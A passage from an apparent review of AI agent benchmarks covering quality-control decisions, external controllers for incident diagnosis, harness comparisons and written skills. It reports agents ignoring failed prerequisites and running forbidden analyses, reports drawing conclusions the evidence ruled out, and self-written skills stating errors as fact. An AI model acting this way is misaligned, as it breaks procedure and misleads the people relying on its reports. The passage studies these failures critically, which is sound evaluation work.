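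| Sector | Cases | Tasks | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete manufacturing | 7 | 48 | Dimensions of a moulded fitting, surface finish, coating thickness, hardness, the best process settings and others |
| Electronics | 5 | 31 | Display brightness, gaps in solder, visual inspection and two attempts to improve a process |
| Process industry | 2 | 12 | Batch yield and appearance defects |
| Services | 1 | 6 | Response times at a service desk |

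Eight of the cases follow real projects, and the other seven follow published standards. All the data are artificial, so the researchers could change them to make a different course of action correct. At 40 points, some versions of the data permit the next analysis (a "go" decision). Others rule it out (a "no-go" decision), and the agent should then stop or take another route. An agent that always went ahead would therefore fail, and so would one that always stopped.

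Peng and colleagues tested 13 models from six companies in the same general-purpose command-line loop, which works much like ReAct. They measured route accuracy, the share of decisions where the agent took the course the data warranted. They scored this from the analyses the agent ran, so a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the final report doesn't use it.

### Inspectors who don't agree

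In one electronics case, a factory accepts or rejects circuit boards by eye and must keep rejects at or below 2%. The reject rate means little unless the inspectors judge boards correctly, so they first examine a set of boards with known answers. The agent measures their agreement with the answer key using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If an inspector matches the key on 80% of boards and guessing would match 50%, κ is 0.6, the lowest value the benchmark accepts.

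In one version of the data, the lowest κ among the inspectors is 0.46. The factory rewrites its criteria and repeats the study, but the lowest κ rises only to 0.55. The agent should stop and report that people can't reliably judge these boards by eye.

GPT-6 Astra calculated both values correctly and wrote that the new criteria had not produced a reliable measurement system. It then requested the production records, calculated the reject rate, checked whether the rate was stable and compared two of the factory's placement heads. All 13 agents continued in the same way. When the researchers added a paragraph saying that a justified stop counted as a complete answer, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped.

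This strict scoring is open to challenge. GPT-6 Astra described the later results as provisional and declined to certify the process, and a manager might find such figures useful. The agent had also been asked whether the reject rate was steady and how it compared with the target, so it was partly answering the question.

### Route accuracy

At the 40 paired points, the agents chose correctly in 92% of go decisions (95% interval 86–97%) but only 19% of no-go decisions (8–30%). The table shows all go and no-go decisions, including go decisions outside the pairs, with and without permission to stop.

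| Model | No-go right (%) | No-go right, with permission (%) | Go right (%) | Go right, with permission (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 79 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 38 | 81 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25 | 27 | 70 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 25 | 78 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 25 | 82 | 81 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 27 | 82 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 23 | 79 | 77 |
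| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21 | 42 | 79 | 77 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 29 | 82 | 83 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 17 | 19 | 82 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 13 | 27 | 77 | 80 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 10 | 17 | 77 | 78 |

Results were worst on tasks that required the agent to change its procedure. In 216 of 234 runs, a chart showed that the process was unstable, but the agent still went on to calculate how well the process could meet its limits. Only six runs completed the correct procedure.

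At two points, a successful trial meant the agents should move on, yet in 23 of 39 such decisions they also ran the analysis intended for a failed trial. They seem inclined to run any available analysis, whichever branch it belongs to, rather than simply to press on.

### Invalid claims in the reports

A forbidden calculation does less harm if the report doesn't rely on it, so three certified quality experts checked whether each report drew a conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. They reviewed 40 no-go and 20 go decisions from 11 of the agents, without seeing which model had made them.

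By their judgment, reports did so at an estimated 47% of the no-go decisions that agents reached (95% interval 31–61%), or 46% if each agent counts in proportion to its share of those decisions. Both figures are percentages of those decisions, not of all reports or of all the claims in them.

Of the 32 no-go decisions that the automatic scorer marked wrong, 17 led to an invalid claim. In the other 15, the report withheld the result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. The experts also found unjustified claims in six of the 20 go cases. By the experts' standard, the agents decided correctly in 50% of no-go cases and 75% of go cases, a gap of 25 points. Automatic scoring of the same sample gave a gap of 73 points. Most of the apparent failure therefore depends on treating the calculation itself as a violation.

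### Defects in the scoring

Peng and colleagues disclose nine defects that they found and corrected in the benchmark. Several could have changed an agent's score:

- The scorer sometimes treated the check before an analysis as proof that the agent had gone on to do the analysis.
- In 18 of 1,261 runs, the agent repeated part of a method's name, and the scorer concluded that it had held back.
- The scorer credited some agents with knowing a result that they had never reported.
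- It could count an analysis from an earlier stage as a later wrong turn. The expert reviewers exposed this one, and the correction changed 48 of 3,291 verdicts.

Another defect was that the description of the solder case referred to a different product characteristic from the one in its data. Without that case, no-go accuracy is 20%, so the mismatch doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers also discarded an automatic test for invented results because all 34 of its warnings were false.

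### Knowing a procedure and keeping to it

To stop at the right point, an agent has to know the rule, get the correct result and act on it. The 13 agents made 548 errors in 676 no-go decisions. The researchers sorted the errors by what the agent had found beforehand.

| The result that should have stopped the agent | Errors |
|---|---|
| Correct and reported | 201 |
| Reported with a wrong value | 111 |
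| Reported with a value that seemed to permit the next step | 101 |
| Never calculated | 82 |
| Not reported | 51 |
| Impossible to verify | 2 |

The first row is the best evidence that agents fail to keep to a procedure. In 174 of those 201 cases, the failing result appears in the agent's record before the forbidden analysis. But a single script can produce both, so the agent may not have read the result before the analysis ran. It also may not have known what the result meant, because the standard instructions included no thresholds and no explanation of which analyses are forbidden after which results.

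A further experiment helps separate these explanations. The researchers gave two models 16 no-go tasks and 16 matching go tasks, with three attempts at each under five sets of instructions.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra: no-go right (%) | GPT-6 Astra: go right (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: no-go right (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: go right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 81 | 19 | 78 |
| Permission to stop | 70 | 70 | 19 | 79 |
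| The same permission, reworded | 70 | 73 | 28 | 82 |
| Rules stated, without permission | 33 | 40 | 44 | 77 |
| Rules stated, with an automatic check | 47 | 50 | 49 | 81 |

The permission included no rule or threshold, yet it more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's no-go accuracy. The model must therefore already have been able to apply many of the rules, and it probably continued because it interpreted the task as requiring a full set of analyses. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly responded to permission but improved when it was given the rules, which suggests that it either lacked them or did not apply them without being told.

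DeepSeek V4 Pro still got more than half of the no-go decisions wrong even when given the rules. Adding an automatic check that compared the agent's reported results with the thresholds made little further difference, although it flagged a failed prerequisite to the agent in 67 of 96 runs. The remaining errors seem to come more from not following the procedure than from not knowing it.

Stating the rules made GPT-6 Astra much worse at go decisions, and it is unclear from the experiment why. An instruction that helps one model can evidently harm another, so a developer has to test it both on cases where the agent should continue and on cases where it should stop.

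Agents' decisions also depend on how fully the instructions state a rule. In 16 additional tasks from genetics, three OpenAI models made between 17 and 23 of 24 no-go decisions correctly when the instructions explained what each failed check ruled out. One check concerned studies that compare the genes of people with and without a disease. If the two groups have separate ancestries, a genetic difference between them may be unrelated to the disease. The models stopped in four of six such decisions when the instructions explained this, and in none when the instructions gave only the numerical threshold.

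The coding and sentencing results are harder to divide in this way. An agent that chose the wrong guideline may have failed to find the right page, or read it and misapplied it, and Soni and colleagues don't try to separate the two. They could give the agent the relevant pages for each case, since any remaining errors would be failures to apply the rules.

In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents that filled in a test they should have left open may also have either lacked the relevant rule or ignored it. A firm would need to find out which, because it can add a missing rule to the instructions, but an agent that ignores a rule it already has needs some other check.

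People don't always follow these procedures either. Only 16 of the 63 gauge studies in the researchers' private collection of quality projects applied one of the standard criteria for an acceptable gauge. No human has attempted the benchmark's tasks, so it is unknown how much better a working engineer would do.

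## Incident diagnosis and the case for a controller outside the model

Many of the quality-control agents carried on after reporting a result that should have stopped them. One remedy is to let a controller, an ordinary program outside the model, decide what happens next and use the model only for judgments. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a controller for finding the causes of faults in large computer systems and compared it with a ReAct agent in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*.

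### An outage in an online shop

A large website usually runs as many separate programs, called services, that send each other requests. When one service fails, others that depend on it often fail too, and monitoring software raises alerts about those with visible problems. An engineer then has to trace these symptoms to their cause using logs, performance measurements and records of recent changes.

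Jha and colleagues describe the system as a dependency graph, in which each point is a component and each link is a dependency. Their example has four services:

front end → gateway → processor → database

Each arrow shows which component sends requests to which. During a flash sale, traffic rises, and each service passes on slightly more load than it received. The database runs out of memory, so the processor times out waiting for it and the gateway returns errors to customers. The only alert is on the gateway.

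The database log contains the most alarming error, but restarting the database would help only until its memory filled up again. The company's system map also lacks the link between the gateway and the processor, so the agent has to discover it from the records.

### How the controller and the model divide the work

The system, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), has a controller that keeps a queue of components to inspect, fetches their records, stores the conclusions and decides when to stop. The model looks at one component at a time and labels it as healthy, a symptom, an origin or undecided. AuditAgent also has a fixed division of labour, but EoG's route through the components depends on what the model finds.

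1. The controller puts the components with alerts into the queue, along with others that look suspicious at the start.
2. It takes one component from the queue and collects that component's records, a list of its neighbours and any messages from them.
3. The model labels the component, gives its evidence and can suggest others to inspect.
4. If this conclusion differs from the stored one, the controller sends it to the component's neighbours and puts them back in the queue.
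5. The controller repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty or the investigation reaches its limit. If a component's label keeps changing, the controller marks it undecided so that the process cannot go round in circles.
6. The controller works out the final set of causes, F.

With L_v as the label of component v,

F = {v : L_v = origin, and no other origin u leads to v}.

In the flash-sale example, the investigation goes like this:

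| Visit | Component | What the records show | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway | Failed calls to the processor | Symptom of the processor |
| 2 | Processor | Timeouts when calling the database | Symptom of the database |
| 3 | Database | Out of memory | Origin |
| 4 | Database | Requests from the processor are 30% above normal | Symptom of the processor |
| 5 | Processor | Requests from the gateway are up 25% | Symptom of the gateway |
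| 6 | Gateway | Requests from the front end are up 20% | Symptom of the front end |
| 7 | Front end | A flash sale caused a surge in traffic | Origin |

At the start of the fifth visit, the stored conclusion about the processor is that the database made it fail. The controller gives the model the processor's traffic figures and a message with the database's new status, which is that the processor's traffic overloaded it. The model concludes that the processor was passing on a surge from the gateway. Because this differs from the stored conclusion, the controller sends the new conclusion to the processor's neighbours and queues them again, so the model examines the gateway a second time.

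Jha and colleagues call this semantic belief propagation, after belief propagation, a method for updating probabilities in a network. EoG passes labels and explanations instead of probabilities, and still relies on the model to judge each component correctly.

Without the messages, the investigation would have ended at the third visit with the conclusion that the database was at fault. The example makes the method look a little better than it is, because the database's records include traffic figures only on the second visit to it. A model that saw those figures on the first visit might have suspected a surge immediately.

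### Results by model

Jha and colleagues tested both systems on 35 incidents from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks, with three attempts at each. The ReAct agent ran on OpenAI's Codex software. It could call the same function that supplies EoG with a component's records, and could also run commands and write Python.

The table gives recall of the true causes as a percentage. A diagnosis counts only if it was right in at least two of the three attempts. The last two columns show the model's input per attempt, in millions of tokens.

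| Model | ReAct | EoG without messages | Full EoG | Tokens, ReAct | Tokens, full EoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7 | 74.3 | 88.6 | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 82.9 | 88.6 | 0.78 | 1.84 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 1.02 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 5.38 | 3.39 |

EoG did not reach this recall by accusing everything, since its F1 was between 79% and 92% with these models.

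The paper's headline result is a sevenfold average gain in F1, which is the mean of four ratios ranging from 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 14 for GPT-OSS-120B. The average F1 rose from 29% to 85%, a little less than threefold.

Most of the gain came from the controller's systematic search. With GPT-5.1, recall rose by more than 70 points before the researchers added the messages, and by less than six more once they did. With Gemini 3 Flash, the two parts contributed about equally, with the search adding roughly four incidents and the messages roughly three.

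The amount of reading may explain a good deal of the difference. With ReAct, the four models ranked in the same order by how much they read as by how well they did. GPT-5.1 read less than half as much with ReAct as with EoG, while Gemini 3 Flash read more with ReAct than with EoG and came much closer to EoG's score. Four models are too few to be sure, and the token counts include text that a model read repeatedly. But Jha and colleagues did not keep the amount of reading equal, so EoG may have done better partly because its queue kept the weaker agents working.

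Jha and colleagues also tried describing the EoG algorithm to the ReAct agent and leaving the model to carry it out. GPT-5.1 then found 40% of the causes in at least one of three attempts, but only 2.9% in at least two. They conclude that the model can't track the investigation and reason about causes at the same time.

The result for Gemini 3 Flash is odd enough to suggest a technical problem. Its recall was 71.4% when at least one of three attempts had to succeed and zero when at least two had to. Given the first figure, the second should be about 27% if the attempts were independent and the incidents equally hard, and higher if some incidents were easier than others.

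### Domain strategy inside the controller

EoG's instructions contain every part of domain strategy. The search starts with components whose configuration changed shortly before the alerts. As a rule of evidence, a component can count as an origin only if something in it changed. The search stops when the queue is empty. The undecided label resembles an auditor's "could not verify", although the final prompt instructs the model to make an educated guess if it has found no origin.

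The ReAct agent had domain guidance too, including a six-phase workflow and advice to compare healthy and unhealthy copies of a service. But only EoG's instructions include a rule to suspect a traffic surge when an unchanged component runs out of resources, and that rule practically gives the answer to the flash-sale example.

The comparison therefore tests a controller and a different set of domain rules together. Jha and colleagues attribute the gains to how EoG handles its beliefs, not to domain-specific engineering. To support this, they would need to give both agents the same rules or none.

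Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, built a similar system, in which a program also controls the graph search, and tested it on ITBench with and without most of its hints. With instructions about particular kinds of fault, its F1 for naming the cause was 0.95 on 19 incidents. Without them, it was 0.70, hardly better than the 0.68 of an earlier version that had them.

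Even the score without the hints partly reflects how the benchmark was built. In five of the incidents, a testing tool had injected the fault, and the tool's record of it was already a point in the graph. The system still solved those incidents without the hints, but a real outage would leave no such record. Kuvshinova and Jin's result shows how much a few lines of guidance can add to a controller's score, though it doesn't show that EoG has the same weakness.

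### How the ReAct runs failed

In most of the failed runs, the agent never retrieved the evidence it needed. It often failed to follow the links from the alert to the faulty component. The agent rarely ignored evidence it had.

The order of work also mattered. Without adding new information, Jha and colleagues rearranged the investigations so that the agent followed the path from the symptom to the cause. The rate of correct diagnoses in a majority of runs improved by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. Choosing that order required knowing the answer, so these gains are an upper limit on what a good search strategy could achieve.

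Jha and colleagues also describe three failures of control:

- Agents dropped their stated plans. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in over half of cases, and so did the smaller o4-mini.
- Agents repeated tool calls. With GPT-OSS-120B, about 12% of calls duplicated earlier ones, mostly because the agent kept retrying a failed call without correcting it.
- Agents wrote malformed calls, with missing or invalid inputs.

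Dropping a plan is sometimes sensible. Some agents failed to update their plans and were right to skip steps that no longer applied. Others forgot steps as the context grew, or stopped after finding one plausible cause. Jha and colleagues don't report how often agents dropped plans in successful runs, so the rate alone can't show how much harm this did.

With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps occurred in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition can't be the main difference. Faulty checking of the answer differed much more between the two groups, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. That difference is partly circular, though, because an agent that checks a wrong answer and accepts it has by definition checked it badly.

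### Whether more steps would do instead

A simpler remedy would be to let the agent run longer. Molinari and Ciravegna (2026) tested this in *Reason-Plan-ReAct* with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model. Their system, RP-ReAct, splits the work between a planner and an executor. Both are language models, so control stays with a model, but the planner never receives the executor's failed calls and long outputs.

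The questions came from ToolQA, a benchmark that requires agents to use tools to search flight records, coffee prices, scientific papers and other data. ReAct had a limit of 20 steps, while RP-ReAct could take up to 100. The researchers then let ReAct take up to 100 steps to retry the questions where it had reached its limit but RP-ReAct had answered correctly.

Performance rose by an average of only 4.8%, which Molinari and Ciravegna take as proof that the step limit wasn't the problem. But that figure matches the change in accuracy across all the questions in their tables, including those they didn't rerun, so it isn't the share of rerun questions that ReAct solved. Averaged over the ten sets of questions, ReAct's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 13.2%, compared with 24.2% for RP-ReAct, so the extra steps closed more than a quarter of the gap. On the hard coffee questions, they closed about half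 of it, raising ReAct from 13% to 29% when RP-ReAct scored 44%.

The selection also left out questions that RP-ReAct got wrong but ReAct might have solved with more time. On the other hand, a second attempt can succeed by luck, even without more steps. A longer run also leaves more clutter in a plain ReAct agent's context. So for this one model, a larger budget helped noticeably but didn't replace the change in design.

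When results were averaged across four larger or similar models, ReAct did better on five of the ten sets and RP-ReAct on the other five. Four of ReAct's five wins were on sets where the prompt included examples from the same field, as the ALFWorld experiments might suggest. On simple questions, the planner sometimes hindered the work by unnecessarily reloading a database or checking an answer.

### Terminal tasks and single-cell biology

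Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 of these tasks in three harnesses. The model passed 43.2% in a ReAct harness. In the two harnesses built for terminal work, it passed 62.8% with Terminus-KIRA and 41.4% with Terminus-2.

These figures come from different sets of runs, because they exclude those in which the grading program failed. That left 44 runs for ReAct, 43 for Terminus-KIRA and 29 for Terminus-2. If the excluded runs were on unusually easy or hard tasks, the comparison is unfair. Even without that problem, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap between ReAct and Terminus-KIRA is about 20 points either way.

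The full benchmark, with 89 tasks and other models, gave a different ranking. Shen and colleagues also used 51 hard software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Harness | Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 57.3 | 56.2 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 41.6 | 41.6 | 49.0 | 31.4 |
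| Terminus-2 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 64.7 | 27.5 |
| GAD, the researchers' own | 71.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

ReAct was the best of the three existing harnesses on Terminal-Bench with both models, but it was by far the worst on software repair with Sonnet 4.6, so a ranking from one benchmark evidently can't be applied to another.

GAD does have an outside controller. The model can ask to split its task into parts, and a program checks the request, schedules the parts and accepts each result only after a separate check. With Sonnet 4.6, GAD solved 13 more Terminal-Bench tasks than ReAct. Splitting accounts for perhaps four of these, since GAD solved seven of the 15 tasks it chose to split, but only three of them when the researchers disabled splitting. The separate checks may explain much of the rest. In the earlier runs, agents that devoted the largest share of their output to checking passed 74%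 of tasks, compared with 36% for those that devoted the smallest share. This correlation may not be causal, because an agent close to a solution also has more to check.

Biology provides a clearer contrast between fixed rules and a free loop. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, tested eight models on 50 tasks in which an agent analyses measurements from individual cells. Each model ran in three designs:

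- A single ReAct agent planned the analysis, wrote the code, corrected it and decided when it was finished.
- A LangGraph system had separate agents for these jobs, with fixed rules for the order of steps and for stopping.
- An AutoGen system also had several agents, but one of them acted as a manager and chose the next step.

ReAct with Grok3-beta had the highest total score of any combination, but it needed two to three times as many rounds of interaction as the other designs. With DeepSeek-V3, ReAct failed completely, because the model couldn't call the tools properly and the run ended as if the work were done. DeepSeek-V3 did produce results in the other two designs, so structure outside the model can help a model that can't run the ReAct loop to produce results.

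Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the systems running on Grok3-beta. Letting the AutoGen agents speak in any order instead of a set one did not change the success rate. Removing the planning stage hurt AutoGen but helped ReAct. The ability to correct errors mattered most for this model, since AutoGen's performance dropped sharply when a run ended at its first coding error.

The total score combines 17 measures, including running time and the quality of the written plan, so it isn't a measure of correct biology. Even the best combinations scored only about 0.4 out of 1 for agreement with the reference results.

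### Experiments that vary both the model and the harness

To separate the harness's effect from the model's, researchers have to run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks and repeat some runs unchanged as a control.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares seven models and three coding harnesses on 45 hard software bugs. Repeating a run unchanged altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case. Switching the harness also altered 13%, while switching the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Of the three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent is very close to a bare ReAct loop, with a single command tool and no context management.

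The choice of harness still mattered for some models. On a larger set of bugs, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a long response was cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard bugs, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five smaller open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They split each average score y into parts:

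y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is the effect of model m and β_h is the effect of harness h. The interaction γ_mh measures how much better or worse a pair does than the separate effects of its model and harness would predict, and ε is variation between repeated runs. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%.

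The same researchers built a ReAct-style loop with parts that they could switch off. One part kept the agent's current plan in view at every turn, a mild form of outside control. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B gave up on web browser tasks after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its success rate fell from 18% to roughly zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did equally well on those tasks with or without the plan in view. Such a reminder may be enough to stop some models from abandoning their plans, without a full controller.

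Results from other comparisons are also mixed. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same ranking on 36 AI research tasks in all three harness settings. But *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) combined ten models with seven harnesses and found that choosing a harness for each model gave better results on new tasks than using one harness for all.

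### Whether stronger models make controllers unnecessary

The argument against outside controllers is that they compensate for weaknesses that newer models don't have. A controller remembers which components the agent has inspected, keeps it working and formats its requests correctly. Once a model can do all this itself, the controller adds cost and may block a good idea that its designer did not foresee. The fixed workflow for medical coding failed this way on injury codes.

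Several results fit this argument. Opus 5.5 did equally well in a minimal harness and in two elaborate ones. Plain ReAct agents also did well in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026), which tested them on diagnosing faults in another kind of infrastructure graph. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a complete diagnosis in 96.7% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 86.7% and GPT-OSS-120B in 55.6%. However, the graph was small enough for the agents to read every relevant record, so they did not have to choose where to look.

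EoG reduced failures by between 78% and 88% for all four models, so the controller was almost as useful, proportionally, to the best ReAct agent as to the worst. GPT-5.1's failures fell from about 31 incidents to four, and Gemini 3 Flash's from about nine to two. In percentage points, GPT-5.1 gained 77 and Gemini 3 Flash only 20. That difference seems to fit the argument as well, but Gemini 3 Flash already found 74% of causes with ReAct, so it could gain at most 26 points.

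A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict whether it needs help. GPT-5.1 was a leading model when Jha and colleagues tested it, but in the ReAct loop it did much worse than Gemini 3 Flash, a model designed for speed. GPT-5.1 may have done worse because it was less persistent, and a developer could improve persistence with training, a reminder or a controller.

The coding experiments provide little evidence about controllers like EoG. Claude Code and OpenCode manage files and context, but neither contains a map of the problem or a rule about which part to inspect next. A coding agent also gets feedback from tests, and an incident investigator or an auditor often has no equivalent.

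Even when a controller doesn't raise the average score, it can guarantee that an agent has inspected every component in the queue, or opened the bank's folder for every sale in an audit sample, and it can keep a record of this. However, it can't ensure that the model judged the evidence correctly, and it depends on a reliable map. Commercial monitoring software can supply a map of a computer system, but an audit firm would have to build its own map of accounts and documents for each client.

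No published experiment appears to have tested a controller like EoG with the leading models of late 2026. Such a test would need a larger sample than 35 incidents with three attempts at each, which is only enough to distinguish large effects from chance.

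## Written procedures given to general-purpose agents

A developer can give an agent domain strategy in a written procedure, often called a skill, without building a controller or changing the agent's loop. A skill stays on disk until the agent opens it, so it doesn't take up space in the prompt on every call, as the worked examples in the original ReAct prompts did.

*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the most common format. A skill is a folder containing a main file, SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a short description. The harness shows the model the names and descriptions of all installed skills at the start. If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, it reads the rest of SKILL.md, and then any other files it needs. The folder can also contain scripts, which the agent can run without reading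 them into its context. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025.

### A procedure for vouching receivables

An audit firm might write a skill like this invented one:

```
Name: vouch-receivables
Description: Use to test whether the amounts customers owe at
year-end are real. Do not use to look for unbilled sales.

A written procedure for testing invoices can require a general-purpose agent to take the invoices and the tolerance from the audit plan, then look for each customer's payment on a bank statement. The agent must not accept the client's own cash receipts report instead. If there is no payment, it compares the invoice with the customer's order and the signed bill of lading. Before reporting that a document is missing, it must search every folder for the invoice number and the customer's name. If the evidence is still missing, it writes "could not verify" and lists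 the searches, and it must not substitute records from another period.

Checks
- Run check_totals.py and explain every total that changed.
- State who produced each document and how it reached the auditor.
```

Steps 2, 4 and 5 and the script each address one of the four recurring errors in *FinancialAuditBench*. Its workpaper templates already list the procedures, so this file would mainly add rules about evidence and when to stop.

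Legal skills can have a similar structure. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a library of 1,251 skills, each covering a type of legal matter. They include known failures, the required form of the document and a final self-check. Earlier drafts had lost numbers and dates, so the agent now has to reconcile them. The self-check also bars the use of client names and deal amounts from the cases that exposed a failure.

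### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much expert-written skills help agents. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted each of 87 tasks, drawn from eight fields, three times with the skills and three times without. The task instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to notice that one applied.

The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

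| Field | Gain (points) | With skills (%) | Without skills (%) | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 47.4 | 23.3 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 7 |
| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 39.6 | 23.9 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3 | 19.1 | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2 | 37.6 | 16 |
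| Mathematics | 9.7 | 55.4 | 45.7 | 8 |

SkillsBench keeps the model, harness, files and scoring the same and changes only the skills folder, so a weak harness lowers the scores in both conditions. This design comes much closer to testing claim (c) than comparing two separate systems, such as AuditAgent and the general-purpose agent, which differed in more than domain strategy.

The design still doesn't isolate strategy completely, because a skill adds text to the context and may contain scripts, which are tools. Li and colleagues did not use irrelevant text of the same length as a control.

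All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Because a strong model has less room to improve, the researchers also calculated the share of failures that the skills removed:

g = (p_with − p_without) / (1 − p_without)

With written procedures, GPT-5.5 in the open-source harness OpenHands improved from 51.5% to 67.3%, which is 33% of the possible improvement (g). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 16.0% to 20.1%, a g of 5%. It was the weakest model and had the most room to improve, but it benefited least, presumably because it couldn't carry out the procedures.

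Some skills supplied a method that agents rarely chose on their own. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistical distributions, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the distribution that American hydrologists use as standard, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. In another task, about hedge funds' regulatory filings, a skill explaining where to find the filings and how to compare quarters raised the pass rate from zero to 68.5%. If this task is one of the nine finance tasks, as its subject suggests, it accounts for more than half of the gain in finance.

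The average gain probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose unusually good skills. Some skills also nearly give the solution. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point to a task about counting flood days, where the skills provide the data source, the location of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

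### Tasks that got worse

Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 runs on that task, which could easily be chance. Still, the runs suggest that some skills did harm. Some prescribed a heavy method where a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better approach the model would have used by default. Others directed the agent to software it couldn't debug.

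Longer instructions may also help less. Scores rose by 0.7 points on average for the five tasks with the longest documentation, and by about 20 for those with short or medium-length documentation. But the groups contained different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

### Procedures that models wrote themselves

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then tried to solve it with that skill.

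| Model and harness | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Expert-written skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The researchers examined a small number of runs, mostly ones with extreme results. In most of the Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened the skill it had written. An unopened skill shouldn't lower a score, so this doesn't explain why the agents did worse than with no skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the effort needed for the task.

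Other self-written skills contained errors stated as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the calculated mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000. This example is uncertain, though, because the researchers later changed the scoring to also accept answers based on millimetres.

### Small gains in software engineering

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found almost no average benefit from giving agents written skills. They took 98 public programming skills and wrote ten tasks for each. Four combinations of model and harness attempted each task once with the skill and once without. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it.

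The result is more striking because the test favoured the skills. The researchers derived the tasks from the skills' content and loaded the relevant skill at the start, so the agent didn't have to find it.

The study found statistically significant gains for four skills and losses for two. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five significant results would be expected even if no skill had any effect. But two of the six are hard to dismiss because the effect was large and had the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for *viper*, a library that handles program settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 of 40 without it. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17 points.

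A relevant skill can make an agent perform worse. One task required the agent to put four files in a named folder, but the skill included a template for a nearly identical file with a different location. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%. An audit skill with a sample workpaper could cause the same mistake if a client's file had a different layout.

The two benchmarks' results can be reconciled. Li and colleagues kept tasks where skills made a difference, while Han and colleagues started from the skills and accepted whatever effect they had. Models have also seen a lot of code in training, and a skill can't add a step that the agent already takes. Software was among the fields that gained least in SkillsBench too.

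### Documents and calculators in finance

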